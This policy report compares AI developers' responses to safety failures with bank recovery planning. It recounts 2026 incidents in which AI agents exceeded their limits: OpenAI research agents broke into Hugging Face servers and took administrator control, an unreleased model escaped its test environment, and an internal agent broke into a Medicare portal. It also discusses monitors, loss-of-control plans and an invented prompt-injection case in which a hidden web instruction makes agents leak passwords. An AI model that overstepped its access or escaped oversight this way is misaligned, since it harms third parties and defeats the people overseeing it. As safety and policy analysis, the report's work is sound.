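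Hugging Face then tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A developer could address this problem in advance by exempting approved investigators from its filters.

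METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Activity dropped sharply by the end of July 13, after many of the agents' runs had ended. METR could not determine why so many ended together. OpenAI had not yet detected the intrusion, so it did not deliberately stop the attack on Hugging Face. Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network until July 19.

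The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers was on July 11, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers, so a correction that begins the next morning could come after agents already have that control.

### Why the early alarms did not stop the tests

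OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. One alert came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly identified the evaluation that had caused the alert but let the run continue.

False alarms make that decision easy to understand, even though it looks bad now. If a developer runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, the developer will get about 300 false alarms a month. If one real incident also triggers an alarm that month, a responder who dismisses every alarm will be right 300 times out of 301 but will miss the incident. Staff who expect odd behavior from a hacking test have even more reason to think an alert is harmless.

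OpenAI has since begun calling in staff at any hour for the most serious alerts. It now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August it was also building tools that would end a test if nobody responded, and clarifying who could pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

This rule is stricter than the one for recovery indicators in European banks, which may take no action after a breach as long as they explain why. That makes sense here because pausing an internal test causes little disruption, is easy to reverse and cannot start the equivalent of a bank run. In the invented example, a pause would interrupt one agent in 1,000 for half an hour. Pausing a large training run or a public model would be far more disruptive, and staff might then be quicker to conclude that an alert was false.

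OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is a weak test of the new system because OpenAI already knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitoring in its investigation.

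The evidence about the response also comes mainly from OpenAI. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and took no payment apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting them in. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, in which outsiders could interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data.

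### Dangerous before anyone can buy it

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. The 2023 list of corrections focuses on limiting what customers can do, but a research model has no customers, and its developer may deliberately run it with fewer safeguards than a commercial model. Preparing to withdraw a product may therefore do little to help a developer control its own experiments.

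Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models broke into real systems during tests before release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. A day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

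A developer can, however, stop an internal model without upsetting customers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause applied to some aspects of training. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on hold for longer, according to *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026). In September it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). No one had built a business on Astra, so OpenAI faced none of the pressure that had led it to bring back GPT-4o.

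### Plans for losing control

All these corrections require that the developer can still switch its model off. In 2025, researchers began to publish plans for emergencies in which switching it off is no longer easy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three of them. Two come from the research organization RAND. Somani and colleagues focus on preparing organizations and coordinating those involved, while Boudreaux and colleagues outline the institutions and rules that a response would need. The third, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is a more detailed playbook that also classifies loss-of-control incidents.

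Gruetzemacher builds on Apollo's classification and matches the response to the cause. For accidental incidents, such as agents from different companies interacting faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading in a falling stock market. If a system actively works against human control, the authorities would escalate deliberately, first isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks and data centers, and cutting off electricity as a last resort.

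The most useful part of this plan for ordinary incidents is its order of steps. Responders contain the system, remove the threat completely, and only then relax the containment. If they relax it too early, they have to start again. OpenAI, for example, rebuilt the affected service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. On July 19, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

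The plan is less useful at the point where OpenAI's response broke down, because Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, which involve noticing an incident and confirming that it is real. A government with a complete plan for shutting down data centers would still need somebody to recognize an alert like the one on June 27.

Officials may also be unwilling to use the most drastic measures. The Swiss authorities preferred a merger to an untested bail-in. A power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher suggests making shutdowns less harmful in advance, for instance by securing supplies of food and medicine, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. This would also help in other disasters, but it would take years and is far beyond what a developer can do alone.

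Drills would show whether any of these plans work, but little evidence from them is public. Published bank exercises, such as the Credit Suisse valuation, have no obvious counterpart among frontier developers. The best available timings come from real incidents. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. After the July 19 alert, it took four days to lock down the research model's weights and six more to find and shut down a version it had missed. A drill could reveal this kind of problem by testing whether the developer knows where all its models are running.

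### When rivals stay on the market

A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue and may damage its reputation or face legal claims. O'Brien and colleagues worried that it would also lose customers to competitors who take fewer precautions. An AI developer's rivals gain most if its model stays off the market, whereas a bank's rivals can gain from its recovery by buying a subsidiary cheaply.

Competition can also make withdrawing a model less effective. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June, the company replied that other developers' systems, including OpenAI's, had the same capability (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). If 80 percent of the people misusing a model can do the same thing with a rival's, withdrawing the model will prevent at most about 20 percent of the misuse.

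This argument is strongest when the danger comes from people misusing a model, and much weaker when the model itself behaves dangerously. Shutting down OpenAI's research agents would have stopped those agents whatever other companies were selling. Every developer can also make this argument at the same time. If each keeps its model available because the others do, the misuse continues, even though they could have stopped it by acting together.

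In a step toward acting together, all the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing", a term for targeted slowdowns, by August 2026, Axios reported. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI paused only certain high-risk training and testing and continued most of its research and product work. Outside researchers doubted that one company's slowdown would change much.

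O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators agree on a common approach to corrections, including how to share information about threats. Sharing would be especially useful when several companies' models have the same weakness, because the first company to discover it could warn the others before announcing the withdrawal of its own model. But the companies would have to agree in advance on what makes a model dangerous enough to withdraw, since a developer whose rival has just shut down a popular model has an incentive to judge its own safe.

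## What have AI developers and lawmakers already settled about the aftermath of a failure?

Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, and a California law has required large developers to publish them since January 2026. The frameworks describe in detail what a company must do before it releases a dangerous model, but give much less detail about what it does after its safeguards fail. Laws fill part of that gap, mostly by requiring the company to report the failure.

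### What the companies promise

OpenAI has published the clearest sequence of steps for responding to an incident. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain it and look for the root cause. Afterwards, the company makes longer-term repairs and checks whether it must report the incident.

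That is a recognizable recovery procedure, but the published version has no severity levels, sets no deadlines of its own and does not name who can withdraw a model. Some of these details probably exist in private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) includes a statement by OpenAI that its response activities have escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. Outsiders cannot tell whether those thresholds are sensible or whether anyone follows them.

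Google DeepMind's language sounds closer to a bank's. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets "alert thresholds" below each critical capability level, the level at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The timing resembles that of a recovery indicator.

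The response differs, though. Most of Google DeepMind's response plans would consist of more safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. A European bank, by contrast, has to persuade its supervisor if it wants a lower threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a critical review, welcomes several of the latest changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

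In an earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would "aim" to share information with government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It limited this commitment to cases where sharing would help the development of safe AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no steps for responding to an incident, but it does specify who decides. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do with its models as a result. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. When an investigation confirms that staff broke the policy and created a material safety risk, the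 company must promptly notify the board and may tell the public.

Anthropic keeps its incident response in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the California law. Its policy page also has a non-binding plan from October 2024 for dealing with jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The company would patch the weakness and retrain its filters. If a patch was not ready, it would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o six months later. This is a recovery option, but only for jailbreaks.

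### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise more. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The company had described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, on February 24, 2026. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, whose contents it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

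The version in force since July commits Anthropic to delaying a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would delay until its own containment matched theirs. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies.

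Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

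A critic quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The critic argued that the old text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that if the policy was meant to depend on competitors, Anthropic could have written that in from the start. The complaint is fair, although the old policy did include an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy makes dependence on competitors the general rule.

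In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. European banks have similar discretion after a breach but must justify inaction to their supervisor. Anthropic gives most of its explanations in its periodic risk reports.

The collective action argument is reasonable for a model that might prove dangerous, but like other arguments about rivals, it is much weaker once a model is doing harm on its own. Anthropic could therefore promise to suspend a model after a confirmed loss of control without contradicting its reasons for dropping the broader commitment.

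### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows what can happen when a developer has no fixed deadline for telling anyone about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs.

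On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "at this stage" nobody believed it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But three other government systems might also have been compromised, and Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026), which he said had taken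 "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

The delay had three parts, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days | A deadline for notification |
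| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A known contact in government |

If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 15 days of August 12, the agency would have heard by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the email by 26 days, a little under a third. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

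Those weeks mattered because the weakness in the portal was still unrepaired and other attackers could have used it. OpenAI knew about the weakness, but only Services Australia could repair it, search its records for other intruders and decide whether to warn patients. A notification duty gets the information to whoever can act on it. Without one, a developer has reasons to wait, since disclosure is embarrassing and another week of investigation would produce a fuller account.

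OpenAI had a huge number of runs to review and may have wanted to be sure of its facts, but a first notice can be short. The email that finally went out described the weakness in a few sentences and offered a briefing.

### What the reporting laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which Anthropic endorsed as a bill, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until January 2027. OpenAI sees a consensus in the requirements these two laws share with Illinois's SB 315.

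The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code also expects companies to prepare for such incidents, and METR (2025) included a section on "serious incident response readiness" in a template framework based on the Code.

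The United States has no equivalent federal law, but both companies proposed one in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on June 2, and Anthropic (2026) followed eight days later with its *Advanced AI Framework*. The laws and proposals compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | What a developer must report | Deadline | Can anyone order a model withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
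| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours | No; the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The European Commission can request it and fine a developer that refuses |
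| OpenAI's federal proposal | Critical safety incidents involving deployed models | None given | No |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Possibly, in extreme cases |

The Medicare breach probably would not have counted under either company's proposal. Anthropic lists four kinds of critical safety incident: the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The agent stole statistics from a third party but, as far as anyone has reported, did none of these things. OpenAI's proposal would cover "dangerous model behavior", which fits better, but only in deployed models, and this agent was internal. Both companies wrote their proposals before the breach, so neither could have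 meant to exclude it.

California's definition is very similar to Anthropic's, so the breach probably would not have met it either. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to California, with no guarantee that Australia would find out quickly. Banking authorities have partly solved this problem with their crisis management groups.

A high bar for reporting is useful because, if developers had to report every agent that misbehaved in a test, officials might receive thousands of reports and overlook the important one, just as OpenAI's staff dismissed a real alert in June. Deciding where to set the bar is also difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, points out that US officials still have not settled which cyber incidents companies must report under a 2022 law. But victims need to know about a break-in even when it is far from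 catastrophic, so the bar for telling them should be lower than the bar for telling a regulator.

### Who can order a model withdrawn?

The US government has forced two models off the market without a law designed for that purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export-control letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

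The controls lasted 18 days. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that the government lifted them on June 30 and that Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5 would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding.

An export-control letter is a poor tool for responding to a safety failure. It restricts who may use a model by nationality, but a model that had escaped its developer's control would be just as dangerous if its customers were American. The letter also gave customers no public standard for judging when the models might return.

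Anthropic's proposal lists more suitable powers as options for lawmakers. A government agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court. It could then issue temporary orders for imminent dangers, but these orders would lapse unless a judge upheld them.

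These limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the list of violations depends on risk reports and evaluations, which come out on a schedule. After a sudden safety failure, the agency might have to wait for a new assessment of the model before it had grounds to act. By contrast, the Key Attributes let a bank's resolution authority step in as soon as the bank is no longer viable.

OpenAI would not give the government this power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would test the most capable ones before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI argues that a new institution should build expertise before taking on more responsibility. This argument has some merit, because an agency that does not understand a model could order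 the wrong correction. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that the requirement will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

The June order suggests that withholding formal powers will not stop the government from intervening, just as the lack of a permanent backstop did not stop Switzerland from lending to Credit Suisse. If officials are going to restrict models in a crisis, developers and customers are better off knowing beforehand on what grounds they would do so and how to appeal.

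Federal legislation could also remove duties that already exist. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal system is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could do this before the federal system works, temporarily leaving developers with no effective rules. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Australia is planning an AI safety law for 2027, and the Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for it.

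### Does any threshold set off a recovery?

A bank's recovery indicator measures the bank's present condition, and a breach means that something has already gone wrong. A capability threshold measures what a model could do if its safeguards failed. It works more like a rule that makes a bank hold more capital as it grows:

| Trigger | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's recovery indicator | The bank's current health | The board hears within one business day and the supervisor within two; the board decides whether to use a recovery option |
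| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | A model's capabilities | A response plan, usually with more safeguards |
| Anthropic's "highly capable" threshold | A model's capabilities and the pace of AI progress | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; a delay in two situations |
| OpenAI's incident response plan | An event that has happened or may have happened | Containment, investigation, repair and any required reports |

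A model can do harm without crossing a new capability threshold. The Medicare agent, for example, was doing ordinary research when it broke into the portal. A rule that halts development would not cover such cases if the trigger is still a capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in 2025 according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, calls for a pause in training when a model shows "critical" capabilities, whether or not it has misbehaved.

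Only OpenAI's incident response plan starts from a failure. The company has since added a 30-minute deadline for serious alerts, but only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Of the measures these developers have described publicly, this deadline is the closest to a recovery indicator.

OpenAI also has some of the information it would need for better indicators. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. For models under the EU's rules, the published response to such a change is a new risk assessment and, where appropriate, an updated report. A bank would also have to specify who must decide what to do and how soon they must be told about the change.

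## What would a living will for an AI developer's safety failure contain?

OpenAI's incident response plan is the closest thing to a living will that a frontier developer has described in public, but it is only an outline. Two papers from 2026 propose fuller plans, one borrowing from bank regulation and the other from fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness.

### Two existing proposals

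*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of post-2008 bank regulation into rules for the models that developers use internally. Living wills become "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", in which a developer commits in advance to a safe way of interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Mehta expects these plans to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis, and thinks the need for them grew when Anthropic dropped its pause commitments.

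Mehta doesn't spell out what a plan would contain, because most of the paper concerns the system around it. Developers and outside testers would report dangers to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of experts with prepared responses. Developers would also keep "safety buffers", such as extra testing and tighter isolation, that grow with the damage a model could do. Mehta estimates that damage with a formula that plays the role of risk-weighted assets in banking:

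$$\text{effective compute at risk} = C \times A \times R$$

Here $C$ is the model's effective training compute, $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ is its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A model with half the maximum autonomy and a tenth of the maximum reach has a score equal to a twentieth of its compute. Such a score could show which models most need a living will, but not whether one of them has begun to misbehave.

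Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies neglect how companies and governments would work together once prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had committed. Officials would then compare the plans and might find two developers that each count on the other's model as a backup, much as a bank supervisor might notice banks that plan to sell businesses to one another.

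Mengesha admits that companies might file detailed plans they cannot carry out, or treat a filed plan as preparation enough.

Neither paper contains a plan for a single company. The nine elements below and the invented case after them are original to this report and draw on the banking rules and scattered suggestions about AI. No developer or regulator has adopted the plan as a whole.

### Nine elements and their bank counterparts

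| Element | Bank counterpart | What a developer would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Recovery indicators | Measures of how its models and safeguards are behaving now, with thresholds that leave time to act |
| Options | Recovery options | A list of corrections, each with a tested effect, speed and duration |
| Essential users | Critical functions | A register of customers whose loss of service would endanger others |
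| Fallback model | Bridge bank | An older or simpler model, ready to run |
| Custody of weights | Records of assets and collateral | A list of every copy and a way to freeze each one |
| Money and staff | Liquidity for resolution | Funds, computers and people that other projects cannot use |
| Authority | The resolution authority's power to step in | A named officer, with deputies, who can stop a model alone |
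| Notice | Crisis management group | Contacts in governments and at rival developers |
| Resumption | Recapitalization before reopening | Tests a model must pass before it returns |

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) separates key risk indicators, which are proxies for a risk, from key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. Developers' capability thresholds are key risk indicators. A living will needs more key control indicators, such as the share of agent activity that monitoring covers or the number of unexplained serious alerts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends thresholds with safety margins and a commitment to pause if the controls cannot meet their targets.

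The size of the margin depends on how fast the harm grows. A bank may lose capital at a fairly steady rate, but an attack on AI agents can spread from one to the next. If the harm doubles every $d$ hours, the developer can cope with at most $M$ cases, and it needs $t_d$ hours to decide and $t_e$ hours to act, the highest threshold that works is:

$$T = \frac{M}{2^{(t_d + t_e)/d}}$$

Suppose a developer can cope with up to 1,280 hijacked accounts, and the number doubles every two hours. If the developer needs one hour to decide and three to act, it should set the threshold at 320. If it needs nine hours to decide, the threshold falls to 20, where the developer may struggle to tell an attack from a run of false alarms.

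For each option, the developer should record what the correction achieved in a test, how quickly it worked and how long it could stay in place. Stopping a system can itself do damage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can halt with a button, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. Many agents are more like the plant. An agent that stops halfway through a payment run may leave some suppliers paid and others unpaid, so the plan should specify the order in which agents finish or undo their work.

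The register of essential users would be hard to compile because a hospital, for example, may use a frontier model through another company's software without the developer ever having heard of the hospital. The developer's contracts would have to require resellers to report such uses. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, calls for documented scenarios for full and partial shutdowns that cover the effects on people, work and costs, and compare these with the damage from not stopping. Each essential user also needs its own way of working without the model for a few days.

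A fallback model has to be different enough from the dangerous one not to share its flaw, yet good enough to do the job. These aims conflict because developers often build successive models from similar data with similar methods, so a capable fallback may have the same flaw. Developers do have some experience switching between models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

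To have custody of the weights, a developer must know where every copy is, including test versions. OpenAI shut down one version of its research model ten days after the alert that led it to act. The plan should also let staff freeze a model without deleting it, because investigators will need it. Gruetzemacher likewise accepts that an out-of-control system can survive for a time in containment.

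The staff a developer reserves for a safety failure should include outsiders. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that a company vet external experts in advance, so that they can help patch a model at short notice. It also suggests that compute providers could cut off the hardware an out-of-control model needs to spread. For that, the developer would need a contact at each provider and a contract that allows the cutoff.

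The officer in charge must be able to stop a model at any hour without calling the chief executive. But an officer with that authority may still fail to use it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the stop button, but nobody did, and he died ten days later. An officer who has stopped a model in several drills is more likely to stop one in a real emergency.

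The notice list should name a person at each government agency and rival developer, because a tip-off inbox delayed Australian officials after the Medicare breach. The plan should also set in advance the conditions for resuming, because a company losing money every hour will be tempted to lower its standards. Existing rules offer little help. Of the 40 laws, standards and company frameworks Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, and none fully covers what to preserve or when operation may resume.

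### An invented case, from first signal to restart

A hypothetical developer sells agents that handle email, payments and computer systems for 100,000 businesses. Someone puts a hidden instruction on a popular web page. Any agent that reads it gives away its customer's passwords and passes the instruction to other agents. The number of hijacked accounts doubles every two hours, and the developer has set its threshold at 320 accounts.

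The developer's register lists 400 essential customers, such as hospitals and water companies. Of these, 250 can manage with an older model that reads and writes text but cannot act on other systems. The other 150 need a working agent, so the developer plans to move them to a rival's model under a contract signed the year before.

| Hour | What happens | Hijacked accounts not yet secured |
|---|---|---|
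| 0 | The count reaches the threshold and an alert goes to the duty officer | 320 |
| 1 | The officer orders all agents to stop, in sequence, within three hours | About 450 |
| 2 | Staff try the hidden instruction on the rival's model, and it works in 18 of 20 attempts; they cancel the move and warn the rival and the government | 640 |
| 4 | The last agent stops; 250 essential customers are on the older model and 150 begin manual procedures, which they can keep up for 72 hours | 1,280 |
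| 9 | The rival stops its own agents; the developer publishes the technical details | 880 |
| 20 | The response team, working at 80 accounts an hour, secures the last one | 0 |
| 30 | A repaired model fails its test: 12 of 3,000 attacks succeed | 0 |
| 48 | A second repair passes: none of 3,000 attacks succeeds | 0 |
| 50 | Agents return for 1 percent of ordinary customers | 0 |
| 62 | Agents return for the 150 essential customers, 14 hours before their manual procedures run out | 0 |
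| 74 | Agents return for everyone | 0 |

The move to the rival's model failed because the two companies had trained on much of the same data and used the same popular software to run their agents. Mehta lists shared data and tools among the channels that could spread a problem across the industry, and proposes that the clearinghouse issue a warning when the same type of jailbreak works at two or more developers. The plan should therefore rate each option separately for a flaw in the developer's own model and for a flaw the whole industry shares, as European banks do for their own and system-wide crises.

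The outcome depends heavily on the officer being able to decide without board approval. If the decision had needed that approval and taken nine hours instead of one, the number of hijacked accounts would have reached 20,480. At 80 an hour, the team would have needed almost 11 days to secure them.

It also depends on the monitoring, which in this case counts every hijacked account. If the monitoring detected only a quarter of them, 1,280 accounts would already have been hijacked when the alert went out, and 5,120 by the time the last agent stopped.

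The test for resuming uses 3,000 attacks for a reason. If an attack still succeeded one time in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 would fail is:

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A clean result is therefore good evidence that the success rate is below one in 1,000, but only for attacks like those in the test. An attacker who rewrites the instruction may do better, so the developer starts with 1 percent of its customers. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026. According to Perez, it trained a filter to block the bypass that had worried the government and then restored access in stages.

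### What a regulator could order in advance

If a regulator had powers over AI developers like those banking authorities have over banks, an obvious first requirement would be separability, the ability to cut off some uses or users without cutting off the rest. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A regulator could require a developer to be able to stop agents without stopping ordinary chat, or to cut off ordinary customers while essential ones keep a fallback. To identify its essential customers, however, a developer would have to collect more information about all its customers.

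A second order would require a working shutdown. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. In 632 cases a stop was possible but absent, and 506 of these lacked legal authority. In cases involving agents or physical harm, however, what was missing was mostly the technical means. A law that lets officials halt an agent may therefore achieve little unless the developer has already built a way to stop it. The evidence on agents is thin, because only about a tenth of the incidents involved them. Two AI models classified the reports, and Perez settled their disagreements about agents and physical harm.

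The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Officials writing the rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. After a shutdown order, the developer would have to preserve the weights and activity records and notify users, and the government would check that it had complied.

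That check comes late, and the bill does not require a drill beforehand, so officials could discover during an emergency that the switch does not work. The Single Resolution Board's surprise drills may be a better example to follow. Once a year, at short notice, a developer could move 1 percent of its traffic to the fallback model and report how long the move took.

A regulator could also limit deployment until the plan is executable. The closest proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law. Developers would have to include the conditions for stopping in their safety frameworks. If the government and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the disagreement.

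*The Frontier Scenario*, a piece of fiction by Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows how this might work. A company called Unicorn AI gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Government evaluators have 30 days to test the model, and they find that its hacking ability exceeds a threshold in Unicorn's own framework. Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy and can't use the model internally until it has carried out the work. The government is enforcing a rule that Unicorn wrote. The story is tidy because a scheduled test reveals the danger, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running.

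The same device could apply to living wills, though the blueprint does not suggest it. A developer that failed its drill could keep serving customers but could not release a more capable model until it passed. Wells Fargo repaired its plan under a comparable restriction, but the whole process took almost two years. A developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

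A developer loses no money when it promises in its plan to stop its agents. But if the agents in the invented case bring in $40 million a day, stopping them for three days costs nearly $120 million. The officer has to decide at hour 1, when nobody can be sure the attack is as bad as it looks. Credit Suisse's managers faced a similar choice and kept putting off measures they had planned.

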